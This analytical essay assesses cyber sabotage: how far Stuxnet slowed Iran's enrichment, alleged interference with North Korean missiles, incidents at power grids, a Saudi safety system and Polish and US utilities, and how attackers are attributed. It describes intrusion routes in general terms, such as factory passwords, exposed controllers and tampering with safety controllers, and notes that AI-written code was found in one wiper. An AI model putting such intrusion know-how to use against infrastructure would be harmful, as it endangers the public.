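- Capacity of the whole plant over six months: 8,692 × 0.89 × 0.5 = 3,868 SWU
- Share lost: 445 ÷ 3,868 = 11.5 percent

Over a full year the share is just under 6 percent. The percentages do not depend on the figure of 0.89, which cancels out.

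In November 2009 only 3,936 machines, less than half the plant, were enriching, and the loss equals 25 percent of their capacity. That higher figure matters only if the idle machines would otherwise have been enriching. None of the eleven cascades that Iran disconnected had been enriching in November, so the immediate loss of output may have been close to zero.

The whole plant could have made up the lost 445 SWU in about three weeks, and the 3,936 active machines could have done so in about six and a half weeks. Iran would have lost a year of the active machines' work only if 1,000 centrifuges had stood idle for almost four years. Lost machine time alone therefore cannot account for an estimated delay of a year or more.

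### The competing estimates

Officials gave the largest figures. In January 2011 Meir Dagan, the departing head of Israel's Mossad, said that technical difficulties could delay an Iranian bomb until 2015. His estimate covered every source of trouble, including sanctions and poor machines, but commentary such as World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War* credited Stuxnet with a significant delay. Sanger reported in 2012 that the Obama administration internally estimated the setback at 18 months to two years, and that some experts inside and outside the government were sceptical. The administration did not publish its reasoning, and officials involved in a secret operation have an obvious reason to judge it favourably.

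The sceptics point to the plant's output. Inspectors verified that Natanz produced 969 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, in the year to 22 November 2009. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2010), which circulated a later inspection report, implies a further 1,327 kilograms by 17 October 2010. Daily output rose from 2.6 to 4.0 kilograms while Iran was replacing broken machines. According to Jones, production by early 2011 was 60 percent above the 2009 rate, and he concluded that Western efforts to slow it had failed.

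Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, reached a similar view in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013). She called the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and judged the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed.

Albright and colleagues respond that rising output hid the damage, because the machines still performed far below their design level. They add that Iran needed more gas per kilogram of product in the months after February 2010 than in the three months before. That point looks weak over a longer period, because Iran fed in 11.5 kilograms of gas per kilogram of product in the year to November 2009 and only 10.2 in the following eleven months.

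Stuxnet may also have caused a halt in enrichment in November 2010, though the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (2010) presented the link as speculation. Inspectors found no cascades enriching on 16 November, and Iran reported 28 back in operation by 22 November. Even a full week's halt would have reduced output by less than 30 kilograms at that year's rate.

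The sabotage more plausibly delayed the plant's growth. Albright and Shire's *IAEA Report on Iran* (2009) counted 7,052 centrifuges that were enriching or ready to start in June 2009. Iran had 8,692 installed by November, but the total then stopped growing for more than a year. NPEC's *Implications for Iran's Ability to Produce Fissile Material for Nuclear Weapons*, written before the losses, had projected 8,856 by the end of 2009 and 14,760 once two sections under construction were finished. In February 2011, Albright and colleagues wrote, as quoted in Dawn, that the attack had delayed this expansion and used up scarce replacement centrifuges, but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium.

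It is unclear how much of the stalled growth Stuxnet caused. World Nuclear News' *Iran continues with enrichment program* reports that Natanz had 54 installed cascades in November 2010 and 61 fully installed two years later, so growth was still slow long after the malware had become public. Iran was filling a second plant at Fordow at the same time, and sanctions restricted what it could buy.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay used the same inspection data in 2013 to weigh Stuxnet's effect against the effort behind it. He concluded that it produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself" (quoted by the Cato Institute). American and Israeli agencies had spent years planning the operation, according to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025). Lindsay argues that weapons this complex slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones and do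 not give weak states an easy way to attack.

The position Albright and colleagues took in February 2011 fits the data best. Stuxnet probably delayed Iran's expansion by some months and made little difference to its stockpile, which grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

### North Korea's missile failures

The reported American sabotage of North Korean missile tests is harder to assess because no inspectors were present. Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in March 2017 that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on the missile programme. They cited an 88 percent failure rate for the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile that failed in seven of its eight flight tests in 2016. Supporters of the sabotage believed it had delayed by several years North Korea's ability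 to hit American cities. The article also gave sceptics' explanations for the failures, including manufacturing errors and incompetence, and did not show that sabotage had caused any particular failure.

The Musudan could have failed for many reasons other than sabotage. North Korea based it on a Soviet submarine missile whose engine sits inside the fuel tank, and lengthened the body, which changes the loads in flight. It also used a more energetic fuel than the country's older Scuds. The missile had never flown in North Korea before April 2016, and the first three launches came within two weeks, which left little time to find and fix a fault.

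New rockets often fail at rates similar to the Musudan's. Vanguard, an early American satellite launcher, put satellites into orbit in only three of its eleven attempts between 1957 and 1959. If each Musudan launch had the same chance of failing as a Vanguard launch, the chance of at least seven failures in eight launches would be about 31 percent. The real chance was probably higher, because launches in quick succession tend to repeat the same fault.

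North Korea began a push to test new and more difficult missiles at roughly the same time as the sabotage programme started, so failures would probably have increased anyway. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist, pointed out in Foreign Policy in April 2017 that most North Korean launches in this period had succeeded and that the failures were concentrated in the new designs. Saboteurs might have focused on those designs, so his point weakens the case for sabotage but doesn't rule it out.

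In July 2017, four months after the newspaper report, North Korea tested an intercontinental missile with a different engine. Sabotage may have delayed the test, but it had not stopped North Korea from developing such a missile by then.

### Choosing a baseline

Measuring a delay requires knowing when the programme would have reached the same point without sabotage, which nobody can observe. Much of the disagreement over Natanz comes from analysts using different baselines instead. Jones compares output with the previous year's and finds no harm, while Albright and colleagues compare the plant with its design performance and expected growth and find some. If Iran would otherwise have expanded steadily, sabotage could have delayed the programme even in a year when output rose.

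The length of the delay also depends on the milestone. Officials spoke of the date when Iran would have a bomb, but if Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, there was no such date to postpone. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict from 1986 to 2012, says it is unclear how close Iran would have come to a weapon without Stuxnet.

### Effects that no centrifuge count would show

The sabotage may have damaged Iran's confidence more than its machines. According to Aanonsen, who draws on Sanger's reporting, managers at Natanz blamed the breakages on human error. Sanger also reported that Iran dismissed staff and came to distrust its instruments so much that it posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. Losing good engineers could slow a programme for years. But these accounts come largely from unnamed American officials, and nobody has quantified the effect.

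Barzashka argues that Stuxnet indirectly helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that the country would otherwise have missed. Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities* quotes her conclusion that the worm was "of net benefit to Iran". Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) reports that she found that Iran had more centrifuges and higher enrichment levels after the worm's discovery.

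Stuxnet plausibly led Iran to improve its security, since Ahmadinejad said that Iranian experts had taken steps to prevent a repeat. The evidence that it made Iran expand its programme faster is much weaker. Output had already begun to rise by the end of 2009, and in February 2010 Iran started enriching towards 20 percent, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor. Both changes came before the malware was discovered in June 2010, so its discovery cannot have caused them. The number of installed centrifuges fell slightly in the months after the discovery.

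The attackers may also have wanted to put off a military strike, an effect that inspectors could not measure. Aanonsen describes an American government under pressure from Israel to strike Natanz and looking for an alternative to both bombing and diplomacy. If Israel waited because of Stuxnet, the operation gained time even if it hardly slowed enrichment. Israel and the United States eventually bombed the site in 2025.

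## Incident reports from power grids, safety systems and factories

A blackout is easier to measure than a delay in a secret weapons programme. Customers notice it, engineers log when it began and ended, and the victims usually give investigators access. Reports on such incidents therefore show more clearly than the Natanz data how hackers get in, how long they stay and what they break. Most of the damage so far has been modest, and staff have often restored operations within hours by returning to manual control.

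### Three blackouts in Ukraine

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway investigated the attack in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The hackers had e-mailed infected Office documents to staff and then spent at least six months in the networks, where they stole the passwords that engineers used to log in remotely. During the attack, they took over the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers at at least 27 substations. They also damaged the devices that relayed commands to the substations, wiped computers and flooded a call centre with fake calls. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The companies had to run parts of the grid without their usual automation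 for months.

The second blackout came shortly before midnight on December 17, 2016, when a transmission substation north of Kyiv shut down and the city lost about a fifth of the power it was using at that hour. Engineers restored the supply by hand in a little over an hour. ISSP, a Ukrainian security firm, thought the hackers had been in the grid operator's network for about six months.

This time malware did the switching. ESET, the Slovak security firm that named it Industroyer, found that it could send commands in the grid's own communication protocols. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security firm Dragos, argued in 2019 that the hackers wanted to do much more than cause an hour-long blackout. Another part of the malware targeted protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when the current becomes dangerous. If the relays had been disabled when engineers hurried to reconnect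 the lines, a surge could have wrecked equipment that takes months to replace. The attack on the relays failed, apparently because the malware wrote their network addresses backwards.

The third blackout, on October 10, 2022, coincided with Russian missile strikes across Ukraine. According to Mandiant's *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (2023), the hackers had entered the victim's network by June and had access to its substation control software for up to three months. They opened the breakers with that software's own commands, so they needed no malware like Industroyer. Two days after the blackout, they wiped office computers. Mandiant estimated that they might have developed the industrial part of the attack in as little as two months. It did not publish the location, the number of customers affected or the length of the outage. Missiles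 also hit the grid that day, so it would be hard to say how much the hackers added to the disruption.

### A safety system and a steelworks

Triton was more dangerous than any of the blackouts, although it hurt nobody. It targeted the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, where an unchecked fault could cause an explosion or release toxic gas. Martin Giles reported in MIT Technology Review in 2019 that the hackers had been in the company's office network since 2014 and had probably reached the plant through a badly configured firewall. They eventually got onto an engineering computer that could reprogram the safety controllers. Each controller had a physical key switch that should have blocked changes, but staff had left it in the position that allowed them.

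The plant shut down in June 2017, and staff blamed a mechanical fault. It shut down again on August 4, and this time investigators found the malware. Controllers of this type have three processors that run the same program and check one another. According to FireEye, the American security firm that published the first analysis, the processors failed this check when the hackers loaded their code, and the controller stopped the plant as designed.

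FireEye thought the hackers had shut the plant down by accident, because with this much access they could have stopped it much more easily. If the code had worked, the plant would have kept running without protection, and its staff would not have known. The hackers had spent about three years getting to that point and still couldn't predict what their code would do.

The attack on Iranian steelworks on June 27, 2022 apparently caused visible damage. A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had hit three steel companies and released what looked like security camera footage from one of them, Khuzestan Steel. The footage shows workers leaving the floor, then a machine spilling molten steel and starting a fire. The group said it had taken care not to hurt anybody. Khuzestan Steel announced that it had stopped production, but its chief executive said the company had foiled the attack.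 An Iranian news site reported that a power cut had idled the plant at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the molten steel in the video. Neither side has explained how the hackers got in, how long they had access or how long repairs took, so this case is much weaker evidence than the Ukrainian ones.

### Poland, December 2025

On December 29, 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and two combined heat and power plants. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, covers most of the campaign. At every farm, the hackers got in through a firewall whose login was open to the internet and required only a password. Much of the equipment behind these firewalls still had its factory passwords. The hackers loaded corrupted software onto some controllers and deleted the files on others.

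The farms kept generating power, but grid operators could no longer monitor or control them. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a minister who said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. That looks exaggerated for the attacks on the farms, because CERT Polska found that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

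The larger heat plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, had intruders in its network from March. They were particularly interested in its control systems, though investigators could not confirm that the same people were behind the activity in spring and in December. On December 29 the hackers tried to erase the plant's computers. Security software detected the changes to files and stopped the erasing program on more than 100 machines. A modified version failed later that day, and no customers lost heating.

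The hackers needed far less time at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that they got in through a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with wind farms. From a router at one wind farm, they searched this network and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password. They began exploring the plant's systems on December 18. At about 7 a.m. on December 29, they stopped the controllers for the steam turbine and the water treatment system and set new passwords to lock the staff out.

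The hackers were still in the network when staff began repairs at about 7:30. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or power. The route matters beyond Poland because many operators regard private mobile networks as safe. Nine days before this analysis appeared, an American government alert recommended such networks for protecting water utilities. They can help, but only if they stop connected devices from contacting one another, which this one did not.

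By July 2026 the main attacks had been formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service, although The Hacker News (2026) noted that ESET and Dragos had pointed to a different group.

### Britain and the United States, July 2026

In July 2026 a cyber attack that press reports link to Iran took a British power plant offline for four days. The government has not named the plant. Zorz (2026) reports in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* that a minister called it a "small-scale energy generator" and that nobody has published how the hackers got in. An official quoted in Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* (2026) described the lost output as "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid's capacity. The outage lasted at least sixteen times as long as Ukraine's in 2015 but had no noticeable effect on the electricity supply.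 Its length may reflect how many engineers a small operator can call on more than the hackers' skill.

The attacks on American water systems began in the same month. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes a very simple method, in which the hackers found controllers directly reachable from the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords. This stopped utilities from monitoring the equipment and sometimes from running it. Some victims reported flooding or a loss of water pressure, and low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. At least one organisation also found changes to the programs that ran its equipment.

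A pump stopped at the treatment plant in Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that residents drew on a storage tank until workers took manual control and restored the flow in a couple of hours. Clayton County in Georgia briefly told people to boil their water. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* reports CISA's count of more than 100 targeted systems, with no confirmed widespread contamination of drinking water. The country has over 150,000 water and wastewater systems, so fewer than one in a thousand were targeted. But Lee, who now runs Dragos, told McLaughlin that he couldn't recall so many systems being targeted at once with effects on operations.

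The campaign continues. Geller (2026) reported on December 4, in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, that a prolific group had expanded its capabilities.

### Nuclear plants: office networks and reactor controls

Most news reports of hacked nuclear plants have been about office computers. In December 2014 somebody published reactor designs, manuals and staff data from Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which runs South Korea's reactors, and threatened "destruction" unless the company shut down three of them by Christmas. The hackers had sent thousands of infected e-mails to employees. The company said the hackers had not reached the reactor controls, and Christmas passed without an incident at the reactors.

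In 2019, officials at India's Kudankulam plant first said that an attack on the control system was impossible. A day later, the state operator confirmed that a computer on its administrative network was infected with malware, but said this network was separate from the plant's internal systems. The malware was a type that collects information, and the reactors kept running.

These intrusions could still help a saboteur, since manuals and staff lists are useful for planning a precise attack. But no government or operator has publicly confirmed a deliberate cyber attack that manipulated the controls of a power reactor. Stuxnet damaged an enrichment plant and also reached staff computers at Iran's Bushehr reactor, where officials said the main systems were unaffected.

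In the closest confirmed case, which was an accident, the Slammer worm got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in January 2003 through a contractor's connection. The worm, which spread at random across the internet, knocked out a display of safety readings for almost five hours. The reactor was already shut down for repairs, and the worm did not affect its shutdown systems. The incident shows that malware can get from the internet into a plant's technical network, but it provides little evidence about whether a saboteur could override reactor protection.

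### Chinese access to American utilities

Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that US agencies suspect of preparing for disruption, has caused no publicly confirmed physical damage. It breaks into networks in a similar way to the attackers in Poland. According to the US agencies' 2024 advisory, the group exploits flaws in firewalls, routers and other devices at the edge of a network, then uses stolen passwords and built-in Windows tools. This leaves little malware for antivirus programs to find. To hide the origin of its connections, the group passed them through hundreds of hijacked home and small-office routers.

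The advisory describes a water utility where the group moved between servers for nine months and reached a machine from which it could probably have accessed the control equipment. In 2025, Dragos published another case, at the small public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The hackers were in its network for over 300 days, and the utility learned of them when the FBI called shortly before Thanksgiving in 2023. They had collected data on operating procedures and the layout of the grid that would have helped them choose what to switch off.

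It is uncertain how much damage this access could do. A group that can log in to a utility may not know how to cause a long outage, and a search or a routine equipment change can remove its access at any time. The Polish case makes the threat look more serious than it did in 2024, because the hackers there started in a mobile network and stopped a turbine within eleven days.

### Custom malware and factory passwords

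| Case | Way in | Time inside before the attack | Physical effect | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Infected e-mail | At least 6 months | 225,000 customers without power | Up to 6 hours |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Not established | About 6 months | A fifth of Kyiv's load lost | Just over 1 hour |
| Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Probably a weak firewall | About 3 years | Two emergency shutdowns | Not known |
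| Iran, June 2022 | Not known | Not known | Spilled steel and a fire, on video | Disputed |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | Not known | About 4 months | Power outage of unknown size | Not known |
| Poland, larger heat plant | Remote login with no second check | Possibly 9 months | None | No outage |
| Poland, smaller heat plant | Factory password | 11 days | Turbine stopped | Short outage |
| Britain, 2026 | Not known | Not known | Small plant stopped | 4 days |
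| Braham, Minnesota, 2026 | Controller open to the internet | Not known | Pump stopped | About 2 hours |

Industroyer and Triton required rare expertise. Triton's makers had to reverse-engineer an undocumented protocol used by one manufacturer's safety controllers, and the resulting malware was of little use against other brands. The hackers in Poland and the United States relied mostly on default passwords and equipment exposed to the internet. A language model probably wrote part of one wiper used in Poland, and CERT Polska found that this part ran more slowly than a simpler method would have.

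The older and newer kinds of attack overlap, though. The 2015 blackout relied on stolen passwords and the operators' own screens, and it lasted longer than the one caused by purpose-built malware a year later. The choice of target has changed more. The hackers of 2015 wanted to black out particular regions, while those of July 2026 seem to have targeted whatever controllers they could find. Even so, *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) describes the campaign against American systems as months in the making.

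### Maschmeyer's trade-off

*The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), by the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, offers an explanation for such modest results. Hackers have to work secretly, through flaws in systems that somebody else designed and runs. Maschmeyer argues that this forces a trade-off between speed, intensity (how much harm an operation does) and control over what happens. Hackers in a hurry learn less about the target, so they do less damage or get unexpected results. Hackers who want more damage have to interfere with more equipment, which makes them more likely to make mistakes or be caught. Operations therefore tend to be too slow, too weak or too unpredictable to have much strategic value.

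Maschmeyer tested this on Russian operations in Ukraine. Counting from the first infected e-mails in 2014, he found that the 2015 blackout took 19 months to prepare and the 2016 one took 31. The second operation was more ambitious, and it went wrong. Triton, which his study did not cover, fits the argument equally well. It took years, could have done more harm than any other case here, and failed because the hackers lost control of it.

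The hackers behind the American water attacks gave up precision to reach many victims at once. The FBI and EPA found that the effect at each utility depended on what the controller did there and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Changing a password stopped a pump in one town but might only blank a screen in the next.

The attack on the smaller Polish plant is a harder test of Maschmeyer's argument, because the hackers got from their first scan to a stopped turbine in eleven days and hit the equipment they meant to hit. But the outage was brief, so they gained speed and control and gave up intensity, as he would expect. Eleven days also understates the preparation, since it leaves out the work of breaking into the wind farm. One scan at the plant began with the address of the main control system, which CERT Polska took as a sign that the hackers already knew something about the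 network.

The October 2022 blackout may be an exception, since the hackers needed months rather than the years the 2016 operation took. Nobody can assess it properly while the size of the outage remains secret.

These cases expose a weakness in Maschmeyer's theory. An analyst can explain almost any disappointing operation after the fact by saying that it lacked speed, intensity or control. At the larger Polish plant, the hackers may have had nine months and still achieved nothing, most obviously because good security software stopped them. The trade-off between speed, intensity and control is best read as a tendency that depends on the defences. Factory-default passwords and exposed controllers, for example, have made weak attacks much quicker. No public case combines quick preparation with severe damage and precise control, and one that did would be strong evidence against the theory.

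### What the public record leaves out

All of these comparisons rest on incidents that somebody noticed, recognised as attacks and made public. The attack on the smaller Polish plant almost went unrecognised. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so the plant's managers blamed them for the stoppage and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. Staff in Saudi Arabia had made a similar mistake with the first shutdown caused by Triton, which gave the hackers another two months.

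Attackers and plant staff can also destroy evidence. The hackers in Poland wrecked the controller they had entered through and reset the devices along their route. The plant's staff unintentionally erased more evidence when they reset the turbine's controllers to restart it. According to The Record, investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router ran old software that kept its logs through a reset.

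Victims and governments often have reasons not to disclose attacks, or no duty to do so. Germany's information security agency reported in 2014 that hackers had caused massive damage at a steelworks by preventing a blast furnace from shutting down properly, but it never named the plant. The British generator was far too small for the law to require a report, and the public learned of the attack from a newspaper about a month later. *Wake-Up Call for CNI After Iranian Attack Shuts Down UK Power Plant* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes a security adviser who warns that size thresholds for reporting may hide how often small operators are hit. Hackers affected more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, but state law keeps individual reports confidential, and Kurrant's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit By Coordinated Cyberattack Statewide* could name only the four cities that had come forward themselves.

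Wartime accounts are even less reliable. In April 2022, Ukraine announced that it had stopped the updated version of Industroyer before the malware cut any power. MIT Technology Review then obtained an earlier Ukrainian document, which said that hackers had temporarily switched off nine substations. A Ukrainian official called the document preliminary.

Missing incidents distort the public record in both directions. Operations that hackers abandoned or defenders stopped early rarely become public, which makes sabotage look more reliable than it is. Successful sabotage that victims mistook for bad parts or careless contractors is also missing, which makes sabotage look less effective than it is. Blackouts are probably overrepresented because nobody can hide one, while sabotage that spoils a factory's products or, like fast16, an engineer's calculations could go unnoticed for years.

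## How attackers are identified and how certain it can be

Attribution means judging who carried out an operation and on whose orders. It can be quite reliable when a powerful government has months to investigate, but it is much less reliable in the first few days, when a government deciding whether to retaliate would need it most.

### Four judgements in a chain

Suppose a hacker stops a power station's turbine, and investigators trace the commands to a rented server in Amsterdam. So far they have identified only a machine. They recognise the tools from earlier break-ins, which links the attack to a known group. They then learn that a member of the group works at a military institute, so they suspect the institute. They still don't know whether a minister ordered the attack, an officer exceeded instructions or the hacker was earning money on the side.

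Uncertainty grows with each of the four judgements. If analysts were 90 percent sure of each one, assuming the earlier ones were right, they would be only about 66 percent sure that all four were right.

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. At the technical level, analysts establish how the intruders got in and what they did. At the operational level, other analysts combine these findings with political and intelligence information to profile the attackers and compare competing explanations. At the strategic level, senior officials judge who was responsible and why, and decide how to respond. Certainty usually falls from the technical level to the strategic, because analysts can learn from code how a worm spread but rarely the motive behind it.

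Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution "is what states make of it". Its quality depends on the investigators' skill, the time they have and the attacker's sophistication, and governments spend more on it when the damage is greater. They also distrust formulas that make attribution look more precise than it is, so the 66 percent above is only an illustration.

Investigators don't have to work through the chain in order. An intercepted order to attack could settle the last judgement first and make the others more certain. In 1998, American investigators discovered a large theft of data from the Pentagon, NASA and other bodies, which they called Moonlight Maze. According to Rid and Buchanan, the Pentagon supplemented the computer evidence with intercepts, human sources and old overhead images, checking whether suspected buildings had recently acquired communications equipment. The investigators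 attributed the theft to the Russian government with reasonable certainty, which few private companies could have done.

### What investigators look for, and how to fake it

Programmers reuse code, so a rare piece of code can connect two operations. Stuxnet shared important modules with Duqu, a spying program. The code was not widely available, so researchers were fairly sure that the same people had written both. Widely available code is much weaker evidence. Cisco Talos, a security research group, notes that unrelated hackers may borrow from the same source, or may copy another group's features to mislead analysts. Leaks also make it harder to identify attackers by their code. After the Shadow Brokers, a group of unknown origin, published stolen tools of the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2017, North Korean hackers used one of them to spread the WannaCry worm.

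Hackers also reuse servers and web addresses, and renting them leaves registration and payment records. A careful attacker can hide by using someone else's servers. In 2019, British and American agencies reported that Turla, a Russian group, had taken over Iranian hackers' servers and tools for its own spying. An investigator who correctly traced a break-in to those servers might well have blamed Iran.

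Working hours can suggest a location. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers in 2014, they showed that activity on the hackers' control servers followed Shanghai business hours and dropped at lunchtime. Language can also be a clue. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, found Spanish slang in a spying program called Careto. Rid and Buchanan consider both kinds of clue easy to fake. A forger can change a computer's clock in seconds, but working another country's office hours for years would take discipline.

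Attackers' mistakes tend to produce the most convincing public evidence. A researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike linked the nickname "cpyy", found in a series of break-ins, to a man called Chen Ping. Details in office photos from Chen's online album led the researcher to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit. This evidence is harder to fake than a nickname alone, because a forger would have had to invent the blogs and holiday photos of a whole private life, ideally years in advance. Even so, some security firms are sceptical of research into online identities.

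Human sources and intercepted messages are the best evidence about who gave an order. Informants can lie, as the Iraqi defector known as Curveball did about mobile biological weapons laboratories before the 2003 invasion. Intercepted messages can also be fake, although the forger must know or guess which channel the enemy is listening to. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies broadcast radio traffic for an army group that did not exist.

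People can copy, alter or delete digital records, but disguising an attack completely is difficult (Edwards et al., 2017). Investigators therefore look for clues from different sources that an attacker would have had to forge separately.

### The false flag at the Winter Olympics

On February 9, 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), it temporarily paralysed computer systems ahead of the opening ceremony and shut down display monitors. Analysts soon found similarities with older code that pointed to several suspects, and SecurityWeek reported links to North Korea, Russia and China. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) suggested that so many unrelated similarities might themselves indicate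 a false flag.

Kaspersky then proved that one of the clues was false. Many Windows programs contain a hidden header that records which tools built them. The header in Olympic Destroyer matched one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group, but did not fit the rest of the file. Kaspersky concluded that somebody had copied it deliberately, so it was not evidence against Lazarus. SBS reported that Vitaly Kamluk, a Kaspersky researcher who later helped to analyse fast16, was certain about the forgery but did not know who had carried out the attack.

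Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2019 that Michael Matonis, an analyst at FireEye, had found a better lead, a server that connected the Olympic attack to a web address hackers had used against American election boards in 2016. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, with the Olympic attack and several others. Russia denied responsibility.

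The forgery probably didn't fool American intelligence for long. Anonymous US officials told The Washington Post 15 days after the opening ceremony that the GRU was responsible. The US government didn't make the accusation formally until 32 months later, and until then outsiders had to rely on either the officials' word or contradictory evidence in the code.

### Triton and the Moscow institute

In October 2018, FireEye publicly linked the Triton intrusion at the Saudi plant to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a state laboratory in Moscow. Somebody had tested tools from the intrusion against antivirus software, and a file path in one of the tools contained a nickname that led to a person apparently connected with the institute. Hackers had also used an internet address registered to the institute to probe targets and follow news about Triton. Their activity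 fitted Moscow working hours.

An outsider could have faked the nickname or the hours. Faking all of this while operating from the institute's own address would have been much harder, so the case for a link is strong. But FireEye's evidence mostly concerned the tools the hackers used to move through the network, and FireEye inferred the institute's role in Triton itself. FireEye also considered whether employees had acted without the institute's approval, but thought this unlikely because the activity had lasted so long.

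The United States sanctioned the institute in October 2020 and unsealed charges against one of its employees, Evgeny Gladkikh, in March 2022. Neither step publicly identified an official who had ordered the attack, so the evidence of the institute's involvement is good, but the evidence of who ordered it is weak.

### Stuxnet and the leaks

Stuxnet's code narrowed the list of suspects. Rid and Buchanan argue that its makers needed IR-1 centrifuges for testing, which hardly anyone outside a few governments could obtain. They also quote Richard Clarke, a former White House security official, who thought Stuxnet's elaborate checks on its target looked like the work of "Washington lawyers". This suggests American involvement but doesn't prove it, since lawyers in other governments could have asked for similar checks.

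Some details seemed to point to Israel. One was the number 19790509, which might refer to 9 May 1979, when Iran executed a prominent Jewish businessman. Another was a folder called "myrtus", which some readers took as an allusion to the biblical Esther and others as "my RTUs" (remote terminal units, a type of industrial equipment). Symantec warned that the attackers would naturally want to implicate somebody else.

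Journalists supplied most of the remaining evidence. In June 2012 David Sanger reported in The New York Times, based on interviews with American, European and Israeli officials, that the United States and Israel had built the malware together. Accounts of the Dutch role at Natanz still differ. Zero Day describes a mole, while the Chinese security company Antiy says a Dutch intelligence service bribed Siemens maintenance engineers.

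Neither government has officially admitted the operation. But American prosecutors investigated the leaks, and in 2016 the retired general James Cartwright pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his conversations with reporters. Governments don't usually investigate leaks of invented stories. American and Israeli responsibility is close to certain, but public knowledge of who did what depends on anonymous officials.

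### Fast16 and the leaked list

The evidence on fast16 is thinner. One of the leaked NSA tools contained a list of driver names, which helped American hackers recognise other people's software on a computer they had broken into. According to SentinelLABS, the list marked some drivers as friendly and others as a reason for operators to pull back, to avoid clashing with another country's operation. The note for fast16, unlike the rest, read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

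A file path inside the malware's carrier program contained the same name, which led researchers from the list to the sabotage driver. Zero Day infers that the NSA or an ally made the malware. This is the most natural reading, but a one-line note isn't enough to tell whether the operation was American or an ally's.

It is implausible that somebody forged a backdated file to match the list leaked in April 2017. The forger would have had to write working sabotage code for obsolete versions of specialist software, then leave it unnoticed on a public website for years. Antiy's *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* says the sample was uploaded to VirusTotal in 2016, which would rule out such a forgery, but Zero Day dates the upload to October 2017, which would leave it possible.

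Antiy calls fast16 an American operation. It accuses the American firm SentinelOne of only hinting at this to keep its foreign customers. It also sees the April 2026 disclosure as psychological warfare, timed to intimidate Iran when negotiations were near collapse. As evidence of motive, Antiy cites SentinelOne's growing government business and its executives' ties to official bodies.

None of this shows that a government arranged the publication. SentinelOne's researchers had already spent years on the file and presented their results at a regular security conference. Antiy has its own reasons for hostility, since it says SentinelOne had singled it out in an earlier report. Antiy praises the American analysis as highly professional and adds no new forensic evidence about who wrote the code. It may well be right about the United States, but it is more confident than the evidence allows. The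 disclosure could also have frightened Iranian engineers whether or not anybody intended that.

### Years to accuse, days to decide

| Operation | Starting point | First detailed public attribution | Formal accusation by a government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast16 | Compiled August 2005 | April 2026, after more than 20 years | None known |
| Stuxnet | Installed autumn 2007 | June 2012, after more than 4 years | Iran, April 2011, after about 3½ years |
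| Triton | Second shutdown, August 2017 | October 2018, after 14 months | United States, October 2020, after 38 months |
| Olympic Destroyer | February 9, 2018 | February 24, 2018, after 15 days | United States and Britain, October 2020, after 32 months |

Crises can be much shorter. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 lasted four days, and the Cuban missile crisis is usually counted as lasting 13, so even the leak about the Olympics would have come too late for both.

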